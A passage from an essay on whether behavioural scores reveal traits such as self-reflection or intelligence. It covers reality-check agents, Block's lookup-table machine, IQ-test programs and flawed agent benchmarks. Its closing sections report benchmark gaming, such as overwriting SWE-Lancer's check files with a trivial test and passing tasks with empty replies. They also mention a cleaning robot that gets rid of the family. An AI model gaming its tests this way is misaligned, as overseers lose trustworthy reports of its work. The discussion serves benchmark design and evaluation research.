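Alexander and colleagues also describe a modification, called the reality check, that they expected to raise an agent's scores. Given a history, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken each recorded action. If it would have taken all of them, it acts as the original agent would. Otherwise, it forever repeats the action the original agent would have taken on its first turn.

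The check never fails in real play, because an agent's real history contains only actions it took. The modified agent is traditionally equivalent to the original, so it behaves identically in every ordinary environment. The two can differ only when an environment simulates them in a history they could never reach.

An environment called Ignore Rewards illustrates how this can help:

1. On every turn, the environment works out what the agent would have done if all its rewards so far had been zero. The agent gets +1 if its action matches and −1 if it doesn't.
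2. A Q-learner's actions depend on its rewards. Sooner or later, its real history includes an action that it would not have taken if the rewards had been zero.
3. From then on, the imagined history with zero rewards is impossible for the agent. The copy of the modified agent freezes on its first action, say a.
4. The rule of the game is now that a earns +1 and everything else earns −1, which a Q-learner easily learns.

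Alexander and colleagues considered environments like this one too simple for practical benchmarking, so they combined two of them with CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the agent has two joysticks that move the cart identically, and it is penalized for using a different joystick than its copy would have. In one experiment, the copy had received only zero rewards. In the other, it had half the agent's learning rate, which sets how strongly each new result changes the agent. They ran DQN and PPO, with and without the reality check, for 10,000 episodes each, and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both experiments.

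The Tempting Button is the environment in which an agent most obviously needs to consider what it would do if there were a button, but by the paper's formal definitions, the check makes no difference there. The imagined history differs from the real one only in its latest screen, and the agent really took every action in it. The history therefore passes the check, and the copy pushes the button just as the original would.

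### Whether the check is self-reflection

Alexander and colleagues argue that looking back over a history and verifying that one would have acted that way is "an inherently self-reflective process". To do it accurately, the agent has to work out what it would have done in its earlier position. They compare the modified agent to someone who suspects they are dreaming and wonders, "How did I get here?" In the 2021 draft, they go further and describe the agent concluding that it must be a simulation and freezing to avoid giving information to whoever is running it.

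Part of the code loosely fits this description, since the agent consults its own policy about past situations. But the published explanation for the higher scores is that freezing makes the environment easier to predict. In real play the check always passes, so it gives the learning algorithm no information and doesn't change how the algorithm learns.

An agent that never checks anything can get the whole improvement if the environment adds the reality check to the copies it runs. Any extended environment can be altered so that whenever it would run a copy of the agent, it runs a copy with the check added. The original agent, without the check, takes the same real actions in the altered environment as the modified agent takes in the unaltered one. The two environments also respond in the same way, so the two agents earn exactly the same rewards.

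Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, prove a similar equivalence for another add-on. They consider video-game characters that are penalized in training for reacting to a player they are supposed to ignore. A guard, for example, might have to ignore the player until the player comes too close to the treasure. To help the characters learn, they add a program that labels each scene with what the character would have done if the player had been invisible. They call this self-reflection "prosthetically built" into the agent, and prove that the actions and rewards would be the same if the environment supplied the labels. They prefer to put the program in the agent because they see the lack of self-reflection as the agent's shortcoming. Since the rewards are the same either way, we cannot tell from them whether the self-reflection takes place in the agent or in the environment.

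Arguably, an agent's commitments belong to it even if they work by changing how others respond. Someone known never to pay ransoms may be safer from kidnappers, and the policy is still theirs. The modified agent can fairly be described this way, but then the trait is something like having a useful disposition in situations that never arise. The exception agent from Proposition 6 also has such dispositions. The reality check turns it into the constant agent, which raises its score from 0 to 1 in the environment that rewards a and lowers it from 1 to 0 in the one that rewards b.

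Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference machine determines whether the check raises Υ_ext. Some machines give most of the weight to environments where the check helps, and others to environments where it hurts, such as one that punishes an agent whose copies seem to freeze. They consider the second kind of environment contrived and know of no natural examples, so they find it plausible that the check would raise Υ_ext under a natural machine, though they too cannot say which machines are natural.

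### Whether a high score requires self-reflection

The two early drafts report a direct test that the final paper leaves out. Alexander and colleagues assembled 25 extended environments and paired each with an opposite that reverses the sign of every reward. An agent that ignores its environment therefore scores 0 overall, as in Alexander and Hutter's symmetric measure. The team ran each agent for 100,000 steps in every environment, with five random seeds.

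| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The agent Simple takes the first action on its list that has never led to a punishment after the current observation. If every action has led to one, it takes the first action on the list. This rule does not refer to what the agent would do in other circumstances, yet Simple has the highest score in the table, with or without the check. So a high score on this set of environments does not require self-reflection. In the second draft, Alexander and colleagues attribute Simple's result to the library's lack of sophistication, and they warn that differences between the learning algorithms may reflect only their default settings.

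Simple might fail in harder environments. One environment in the library comes closer to measuring self-reflection. It presents statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewards the agent for judging correctly whether they are true. But if the agent's behaviour is stable, it can gradually learn the right answer to each statement from the rewards and memorise it like any other fact. To prevent this, a tester would have to keep presenting statements about situations the agent had not met before, and reward it for answering correctly the first time.

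Self-reflection isn't sufficient for a high score either. An agent might correctly predict that it would push a button if it saw one, yet keep pushing because each push earns a point. It would average −0.5 in the Tempting Button. To do better, it would also have to work out how its disposition affects its rewards and then change that disposition. If the reality check counts as self-reflection, the table also shows that self-reflection can fail to help, since the random agent still scores 0 with the check and Simple does slightly worse. Alexander and colleagues explain that an agent with little capacity to learn cannot take advantage of a more predictable environment.

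### Whether the environment can see inside the agent

An environment that simulates an agent cannot reward it for how it works internally, because the definition of Υ_ext requires the environment to respond identically to any two programs that compute the same function. As with universal intelligence, such programs get the same score, even if only one of them examines itself. Υ_ext improves on universal intelligence by also taking into account what an agent would do after impossible histories.

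The learning-rate environment is an exception. It reads the agent's learning rate from its program, makes a copy of the agent with half that rate, and gives the agent +1 when its action matches the copy's and −1 otherwise. Alexander and colleagues take this as a sign that extended environments can encourage agents to learn about their own internal mechanisms.

Suppose two programs learn at a rate of 0.2. One reads the rate from a setting labelled "learning rate". The other has 0.2 written directly into its calculations and has the same setting but never uses it. They compute the same function. When the environment halves the setting in a copy of each program, the first program's copy learns more slowly and sometimes acts differently from the original, which loses the program points. The second program's copy behaves as before, so it always matches the original and the program earns +1 every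 turn. Because the environment treats these two programs differently, it does not meet the definition of a computable extended environment and is not among those Υ_ext sums over. In the 2021 draft, Alexander and colleagues say that this environment needs their practical software framework instead of the formal definition. The library also includes an environment that uses a debugger to count the steps an agent's program takes before it acts, and rewards quick agents.

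The software can inspect an agent's program, even though the formal measure cannot. But the program with the unused setting earns a perfect score because of how its code is written, even though it has no information about its own learning rate. To reward self-reflection by reading programs, the tester would first have to know which parts of a program perform it.

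## Philosophical arguments on behaving as if one has a trait

No measure based on reward can distinguish two agents that act identically in every situation, real or simulated. This is a defect only if such agents can still differ in the trait. If being creative just means acting creatively in every situation, a perfect mimic of creativity is creative. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether acting as if one has a trait is enough to have it, mostly with conversation as the test and intelligence in general as the trait.

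### Turing's test and the oral exam

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with one about an imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that became standard, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

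Turing meant success in the imitation game to count in a machine's favour, but he didn't mean failure to count against it. He granted the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He wrote that this objection need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners already use follow-up questions to find out whether students understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet writer why a line has "a summer's day" instead of "a spring day". The writer answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that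 Jefferson would call a machine that kept giving answers like these an "easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover such things as a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

The recording is a replay agent, and one unexpected question exposes it. An agent with a stored answer to every follow-up question is much harder to expose.

### A machine that stores every conversation

Ned Block's machine, which Legg and Hutter were asked about, is an agent of this kind. Block described it in 1981 in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He first strengthened the theory he wanted to attack by removing the human judge from Turing's test, because simple programs fool human judges. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, about 200 lines of code that picked out key words such as "father", impressed his secretary so much that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block instead defined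 conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not the quality that one person has more of than another.

His machine works as follows:

1. In an hour, people can type only finitely many different conversations. A large team lists all those in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps by imagining what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say.
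2. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is over.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the idea to a brief remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956. Block turned it into an argument with three premises:

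- If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
- The machine has that capacity.
- The machine is not intelligent. In Block's words, it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He doesn't require the processing to resemble ours. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He concludes only that at least one kind of processing, looking up stored replies, doesn't count as intelligent.

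### Capacities and records of behaviour

One defence of behavioural tests is that what matters is an agent's capacity, meaning what it could do, and that its past behaviour is only evidence of this. The defence rules out lucky successes, such as a monkey that happens to type sensible replies, and the replay agent, which has no reply to a question that is not on its list. It does not rule out Block's machine, which has a reply ready for every question, including those that nobody will ever ask. Block had himself put the word "capacity" into the definition to make it as strong as possible.

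A defender might add that the machine's capacity runs out after an hour. Block answers that human capacity runs out too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. The defender might reply that a person with unlimited memory and no boredom could go on forever, whereas the machine could not. Block accepts this, because to describe such a person we have to distinguish the mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation, and then we are no longer defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

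Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a capacity to succeed under ideal conditions. This definition has the same drawback, because a tester has to know something about how an agent works to say which conditions are ideal for it.

### Whether the table could exist

Block considered the objection that his machine is too big to build. He roughly estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. That is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. He also imagined a universe with infinitely divisible matter, in which the tapes would fit inside a head.

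This is a good reply for someone defining intelligence, but testers usually want only evidence about agents that exist. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing on these grounds. They read him as claiming only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the imitation game think, so an impossible machine is not a counterexample to his claim.

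Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test a machine could pass by looking up its replies in a stored table of conversations. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, so each second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. He gave the machine a memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. This memory would run out after 37 seconds, and a universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. If signals have to cross the memory before the machine can reply, the limit drops to 27 seconds. A memory a mile in radius with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds. Block had suggested shrinking the table by restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. This probably wouldn't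 help much, because 5 bits per word is already equivalent to choosing among only 32 equally likely words.

An agent that converses sensibly for several minutes, whatever the interrogator types, therefore can't be using a complete table. It might still have a partial table and get lucky, but Shieber argues that random sampling can rule this out. If an agent can handle less than half of all possible questions and a tester draws k questions at random, the probability that the agent answers more than three quarters of the k questions well is below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

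The weakness in Shieber's calculation is its assumption that questions are drawn at random. Real interrogators ask about the weather far more often than about most things, so a program with good replies to common questions will do better than the fraction of possible questions it covers would suggest. Block proposed such a program, a hybrid that combines a relatively small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since people in long tests also misread questions, get bored and ramble. Shieber's calculation rules out the complete table but not this hybrid, which is closer to what a tester is likely to meet.

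### Making efficiency part of the definition

Others have responded to the size of the table by adding efficiency to the definition of intelligence. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) judges systems by whether the resources they need to pass the test grow polynomially or exponentially with the length of the conversation. The table's resources grow exponentially. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar score, which divides the logarithm of the number of a system's independent outputs by the number of bits needed to specify the system. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (mb), which is about 0.00002 for a million one-bit entries.

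The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a proposal of this kind to Block in 1978, and Block welcomed it as a concession to psychologism. Requiring an agent to avoid an exponentially large search puts a condition on its internal processing, as psychologism says we must. Block also thought this was the wrong condition, because human brains may only postpone exponential growth for long enough to be useful, rather than avoid it altogether. The condition might therefore exclude people unless postponement is enough to meet it, in which case some version of his machine might also qualify.

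Shieber partly answers the charge of surrender. Because storage is limited, a long enough test shows from behaviour alone that an agent's memory is compact compared with a full table. The tester therefore learns something about the agent's inner workings, but only that they don't rely on such a table.

### Whether the intelligence belongs to the builders

Block says that all the intelligence his table machine exhibits is that of its programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation and deserves the credit. But if engineers build general methods of learning and problem-solving into a machine, he thinks its achievements are its own, just as ours are our own although our parents helped to produce our abilities.

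Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well he plays. For Block, the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because it borrows from its programmers. Their intelligence only explains why it seems clever. He adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the tapes.

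McDermott attacks the argument at this point. If scientists one day write a program that models a human mind well enough to hold a conversation, another program could work out the model's reply to every possible conversation and store the replies in a table. No person would have thought up any of them. McDermott regards this table as an optimised version of the model, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan, so anyone who grants mental states to the model should also grant them to the table.

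His example shows that we can't dismiss a table just because clever people filled it in. But he must also assume that mental states survive this kind of optimisation, which Block would deny. Few people would say that a printed multiplication table multiplies, even though it contains the results of multiplying.

### Creativity that affects performance and creativity that doesn't

Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and apply the same argument to creativity, understanding, emotion and consciousness. If creativity measurably affects how well an agent performs in some well-defined environment, their measure already counts it, because the measure covers all such environments. If creativity has no such effect in any environment, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They expect that creativity, appropriately defined, does have a significant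 effect, because it helps an agent adapt.

The argument succeeds for that aim, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to measure creativity. In a game that rewards new tools, one agent might invent its tools while another takes designs from a stored list, and both might earn 50 points. The first agent would earn nothing without its creativity, but we couldn't tell from their scores which agent was creative.

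In the nineteenth century Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing answered that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by a teacher. He added that machines often surprised him, though he expected critics to credit the surprise to his own creative mental act. Surprise is a poor criterion of originality, since Block's machine would surprise everyone who hadn't read its tapes. Block's remark about Jones suggests a better criterion, whether anyone had worked out that answer to the problem before the test began. A tester can apply it only with some knowledge of where the agent's answers come from.

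### Whether maximising reward requires intelligence

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton went further than Legg and Hutter and proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) quotes their example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To maximise that reward, the robot must presumably tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them, remember where they are, predict messes from what people say and persuade children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues conclude that maximising cleanliness must yield all these abilities.

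If they are right, a high enough reward is evidence of the abilities behind it. Glukhov answers that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. The designers would have to rule this out with constraints, which would come from human intelligence. He also mentions economic models in which traders with no intelligence produce realistic market behaviour by following the rules of an auction. He suggests that the complexity comes from the rules rather than the traders.

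Glukhov objects more broadly that the hypothesis repeats behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an organism's history of stimuli and rewards. Behaviourism's stimuli, responses and reinforcements correspond to the observations, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues had denied the resemblance, arguing that their agents can construct and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even the most radical behaviourists allowed for internal states but considered them secondary. He quotes the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained language by the benefits of cooperating, taking advice and heeding warnings, much as Silver and colleagues explain it by the pursuit of reward.

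The parallel doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because Skinner's theory is about how behaviour develops, while Block argues against a theory of what intelligence is. Someone could hold that reward produces intelligence and still agree with Block that intelligence is more than behaviour.

The word "must" is harder to defend. In a kitchen where every day went the same way, a robot could earn full reward by repeating a fixed list of movements. Silver and colleagues' argument requires a kitchen so varied that no shortcut works, and whether a given environment is varied enough is an empirical question. The hypothesis is plausible as a prediction about what learning agents will usually acquire in such environments, but it doesn't allow a tester to infer that a robot has the abilities from its reward in one particular kitchen.

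### Failing a test for unrelated reasons

An agent can also have a trait and fail to show it. Block mentions intelligent beings who are paralysed, or who believe that acting intelligently is not in their interest. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, though his poor arithmetic has no bearing on whether he thinks. A machine in the imitation game would have to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to pass as human.

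Judges also make errors. Legg and Hutter describe a restricted Turing test in which one judge mistook a human contestant for a machine because the contestant knew so much about Shakespeare.

Legg and Hutter describe a further difficulty with tests that use rewards, drawn from research on animals. Nobody can explain the task to a rat, so the rat must discover from the rewards what the experimenter wants. A low score may mean it couldn't solve the problem or never found out what the problem was. The form of the task matters too, since rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. Similarly, an agent that can't tell red tiles from green ones will fail the tile game, however good it is at finding patterns.

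Millière and Rathkopf warn of two opposite mistakes in judging language models by human standards. One is to treat a failure as proof that the ability is missing, when something incidental to the ability caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a success because the model's method differs from ours. Turing anticipated the first warning in his remark about unfamiliar kinds of thinking, and Block's Martians illustrate the second. A tester can guard against the first mistake by changing incidental features, such as the colours of the tiles or the way the agent learns the goal, and checking whether the failure persists.

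### What evidence each view would accept

How much evidence a tester needs depends on what they think a trait is. Three common views differ on the earlier game with 16 repeating patterns, in which a learner and a table agent always make the same guesses.

A behaviourist thinks that having a trait is being disposed to behave in certain ways, and would accept scores from a large, random sample of situations as evidence of it. On this view, the learner and the table agent have equal claim to the trait within the game, and examining their mechanisms would add nothing. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) also define intelligence as a disposition, and they give a reason to ignore mechanisms, which is that people with very different brains can be equally intelligent. But they argue that performance generally doesn't carry over to a new context, so the disposition belongs to an agent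 and its surroundings together. On their view, scores from one setting support a conclusion only about the agent in that setting.

For a functionalist, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and behaviour. A functionalist would therefore want to intervene on the agent as well as observe it. A single number sets how many steps back the learner looks, and changing it from four to three affects all of the learner's later guesses. Changing one of the table agent's 143 entries affects only its guess after one particular history. This is good evidence that the learner has a state that plays the causal role of a rule and that the table agent has none. The evidence would be equally good whether the learner ran on neurons or silicon.

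Someone who defines the trait by its mechanism would ask for more than states with matching roles, because two systems could share those and still work differently. Block imagined a robot whose computer holds a description of your psychology and deduces what you would do next. A functionalist might well accept the robot as a thinker, but Block doubted that manipulating descriptions of thoughts amounts to thinking. Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far. To satisfy the mechanist, a tester would have to trace the process that produced the answers and match it to an account of the process that constitutes the trait. Block had no such account for intelligence. He wrote that his machine lacked the necessary "richness" of processing, and that he wished he could say more about what that was.

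## Simple programs that pass tests they were expected to fail

Nobody will ever build Block's table machine, but researchers can write much simpler programs and run them on real tests. A baseline agent is a simple program that the tester assumes lacks the trait. If it passes the test, passing is not sufficient evidence of the trait. To draw this conclusion, the tester only needs to be confident that the program lacks the trait, and doesn't need a full account of what intelligence or creativity is.

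A replay agent can pass any deterministic test, but only if someone gives it the winning moves. A simple program that passes without its author having seen the answers is a more practical worry, because developers could produce something like it by accident.

If a simple program passes a test, then an agent can pass without the trait the test is meant to measure. Other agents may still have passed by using that trait. People who score well on an IQ test, for example, are no less intelligent because a program has matched their scores. If the program fails, the tester has ruled out one shortcut, but others may remain.

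### A short program with an average IQ

The best-known baseline is a program of about 960 lines that Sanghi and Dowe ran on twelve IQ tests in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003). According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), the program was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It came with a list of 25,143 words.

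The program searches each question for keywords that identify its type, then applies rules written for that type. For example, it treats a question as a number series if the question contains one of the words "insert", "what" or "which" and one of the words "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series". Sanghi and Dowe found that most IQ tests use the same few types of question. They worked out methods for most of these types but had programmed only two of the methods by the time of the paper.

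| Type of question | Example | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Next number or letter | 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, ? | Checked for common kinds of series |
| Letters that complete two words | wi..nt | Searched the word list for letters that fit both |
| Missing number in the middle | 10, 20, ?, 40, 50 | Not yet programmed |
| Grid of numbers | Each column is double the one before | Not yet programmed |
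| Directions | Three blocks east, right turn, four steps: how far from the start? | Not yet programmed |
| Comparisons | A is taller than B, B is taller than C | Not yet programmed |
| Codes | If KNOW is 20 23 24 32, what is CODE? | Not yet programmed |
| Odd one out, pictures | Find the word or shape that doesn't belong | Not yet programmed |

(Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later listed the missing number in the middle among the types the program could handle, which contradicts the original paper.)

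For a number series, the program checks whether the terms rise by a fixed amount, as in 7, 10, 13, 16, or by a fixed multiple, as in 3, 6, 12, 24. It also checks for squares, cubes and Fibonacci series, in which each term is the sum of the previous two. It recognises some hybrids too, such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each term is the sum of the previous two plus 2. For the word puzzle in the table, it tries pairs of letters until it finds one that completes both words, such as "de" in "wide" and "dent".

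When the program could not attempt a question with n options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, the average score from random guessing. With this allowance, the program averaged 96.27 across the twelve tests, compared with a human average of about 100.

The program's scores varied widely around the average. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 108 on a test from an organisation called A.C.E. On the other three it scored 59, 60 and 84. If we count Eysenck's eight tests as one source, the average over the five sources drops to about 83. Sanghi and Dowe explain that the program did well on tests that concentrate on mathematics, patterns and logic, and badly on those that require general knowledge and language.

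They had themselves written that a program should ideally not be test-specific, and that it would be abnormal to score above 120 on one IQ test and below 50 on another. The program's gap of more than 50 points is nearly as large. A single Eysenck test would have suggested ordinary intelligence, but a tester who gave several different tests and compared the scores would have had good reason for suspicion. Psychologists recommend looking for this kind of convergent evidence.

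Sanghi and Dowe also helped the program by retyping most of the questions in a form it could read, so that "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". A small change in wording could make it fail. Understanding a question is arguably part of what an IQ test measures, and on many questions a person did some of that work for the program. Sanghi and Dowe expected a better parser to reduce the need for help, and additional question types to raise the score. Even so, their experiment shows only that a program with a few rules can answer enough IQ questions to get an average score once someone has put the questions into a suitable form.

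### Why a good test for people may be a bad one for machines

In February 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to have their systems take IQ tests. He first aimed the challenge at Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and doubted that anyone would accept it soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that a student project had already done much of what he asked. Detterman had set two levels, and he would count a system as truly intelligent only if it passed kinds of tests that its programmers had not seen in advance. The student program did not clearly meet that standard, but it had passed tests that were new to it.

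Dowe and Hernández-Orallo do not dispute that IQ tests measure intelligence well in people. They object that psychologists have spent more than a century refining the tests for one species, and so can take a great deal for granted. Nearly everyone who sits an IQ test can follow a conversation, recognise objects and learn a new game, so the test doesn't need to check for these abilities. It can use a few tasks on which people's performance happens to correlate with their other abilities, but a program may be able to do those few tasks and nothing else.

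The usual statistical methods fail for the same reason. Psychologists judge how hard a question is by how many people get it wrong, but there is no standard population of machines, and a programmer can easily write a program that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones. Psychologists also value a question if people who answer it correctly tend to do well on other mental tests. Series completion questions are excellent by this measure, yet they were among the few things the Perl program could do. Conversely, reading distorted letters is probably a poor measure of a person's intelligence, yet for years websites used it to keep programs out.

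Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that choosing only IQ questions that current programs fail would turn the IQ test into a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to tell people from bots. Testers would be selecting questions for how well they separate people from the latest software, and would have to replace them whenever the software improved.

They prefer to derive the difficulty of questions from mathematics instead. Hernández-Orallo had already tried this in the C-test, which asks people to complete series. The difficulty of each series is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it, and the test used difficulties from 7 to 14. In a small trial, people's scores correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But the Perl program did slightly better than people on the C-test too, and solved some of its hardest series. Defining difficulty precisely therefore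 did not prevent the problem. The correlation with IQ was good evidence that the C-test measured something relevant in people, but the program's score shows that this evidence does not apply to machines.

### People and a basic learning program on the same test

A program can specialise in a narrow test such as a list of series. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a broader test based on Legg and Hutter's idea of averaging rewards over many environments. They called it an anytime intelligence test because the tester could stop it at any moment and have an approximate score, which would become more accurate with more time. It was meant to suit people, animals and machines of any speed, and to adjust its difficulty to the test-taker. They also required the environments to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random would have an expected score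 of zero.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a simplified version of the test, without the timing or the adjustable difficulty. They gave it to people and to Q-learning, the basic learning algorithm that did badly on the Tempting Button.

The test works as follows:

1. The player stands in one of several connected cells and can move to some of the others or stay put.
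2. Two characters called Good and Evil move around the same cells. Each repeats a fixed list of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones.
3. The player can see all the cells but doesn't know which character is which. To do well, the player has to work this out and then predict where Good will go.
4. The score is the average reward per step, which can range from −1 to 1.

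Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine cells and lasting between 20 and 80 steps. The researchers generated 20 tests and gave each one to a different person and to Q-learning. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given the answer away.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = .506). This does not prove that the two groups are equal, and 20 people is a small sample. But the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, so the people were probably not far ahead.

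Q-learning had an important advantage in the comparison because the researchers had tuned it beforehand. They tried 400 combinations of its two main settings on environments of this kind, with 1,000 sessions for each, and kept the best. The people had no such preparation, but they could carry what they learned from one environment to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge these problems but still think the main fault is that the test is not general enough. They "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent", so they reason that a test that puts it level with university staff cannot be measuring the real difference. This assumption is weaker than the one behind most baselines. Q-learning does learn from rewards, and the argument requires only that it have much less intelligence than a person, not that it have none.

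People and Q-learning both earned less reward when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns. The correlation between complexity and reward was −.257 for people and −.444 for Q-learning. The test therefore seems to have measured something to do with finding patterns, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say it missed everything else that people are good at. For instance, Good and Evil never react to the player, and little that a player learns in one environment is useful in the next.

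They trace this to the weighting that Legg and Hutter recommend. If simple environments are much more likely than complex ones, almost none of the environments in a short test will contain other agents worth understanding or knowledge worth building up. They suggest giving more weight to environments that do. This may well make a better test, but the tester would still have to show that such environments require the abilities in question.

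### Earning credit by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a baseline agent that takes no action passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents deal with simulated customers. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35 per cent.

The do-nothing agent passes because some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A good agent would look up the rules and refuse. The benchmark counts such a task as a success if the airline's database is unchanged at the end, and an agent that returns an empty reply doesn't change it either. Impossible requests make up 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of a similar set of shopping tasks.

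This doesn't mean that the GPT-4o agent was worse at airline work than an agent that does nothing. Its 35 per cent could have come entirely from the 62 ordinary tasks in every 100, or entirely from the 38 impossible ones. An agent that scores 50 per cent must have solved ordinary tasks worth at least 12 points, but we can't tell from the score whether it solved more. Subtracting 38 from every score would not help, because an agent that tries to be useful may change a ticket it should have left alone and so fail an impossible task. The tester has to report the two kinds of task separately. A stricter test would pair each impossible request with a similar one that the rules allow and give credit only for getting both right, so the do-nothing agent would score zero on the pairs.

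Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark for agents should meet two conditions. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the scoring method passes an agent if and only if it has completed the task. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and outcome validity in seven.

Several of these problems would let very simple programs pass:

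- In τ-bench, an agent that prints the whole database passes a further 2 per cent of the airline tasks, because the scoring method only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply.
- In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, some tasks have "N/A" as the correct answer. A language model acts as the judge and accepts an empty reply to them.
- In SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs, an agent can overwrite the files that check its work with a test that 1 equals 1. It would then score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs.

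The last of these requires some knowledge of how the files are arranged, but a fixed script could do it without being able to write the software the jobs call for.

Baselines like these can only reveal scores that are too high. OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer, gave scores that were too low because websites had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section and lowered a leading open-source agent's score there by 28 percentage points. To catch this kind of error, Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program known to solve every task and checking that it passes. By running both this program and a do-nothing agent, a tester can check with little effort whether the scoring method gives the right result at the two extremes.

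Safety evaluations are particularly easy to pass by doing nothing when they reward a model for what it doesn't do. If an evaluation asks for instructions for making weapons and counts the replies that provide them, ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, would get a perfect score. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* explains that the program turns the user's keywords into simple phrases or questions, or falls back on a stock prompt such as "please go on". It has no instructions to give and cannot recognise a dangerous request. Its score is correct if safety means only that a system does no harm. To test whether a system can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the evaluation also has to include harmless requests and check that the system answers them properly, which ELIZA could not do.

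### Deciding which programs lack the trait

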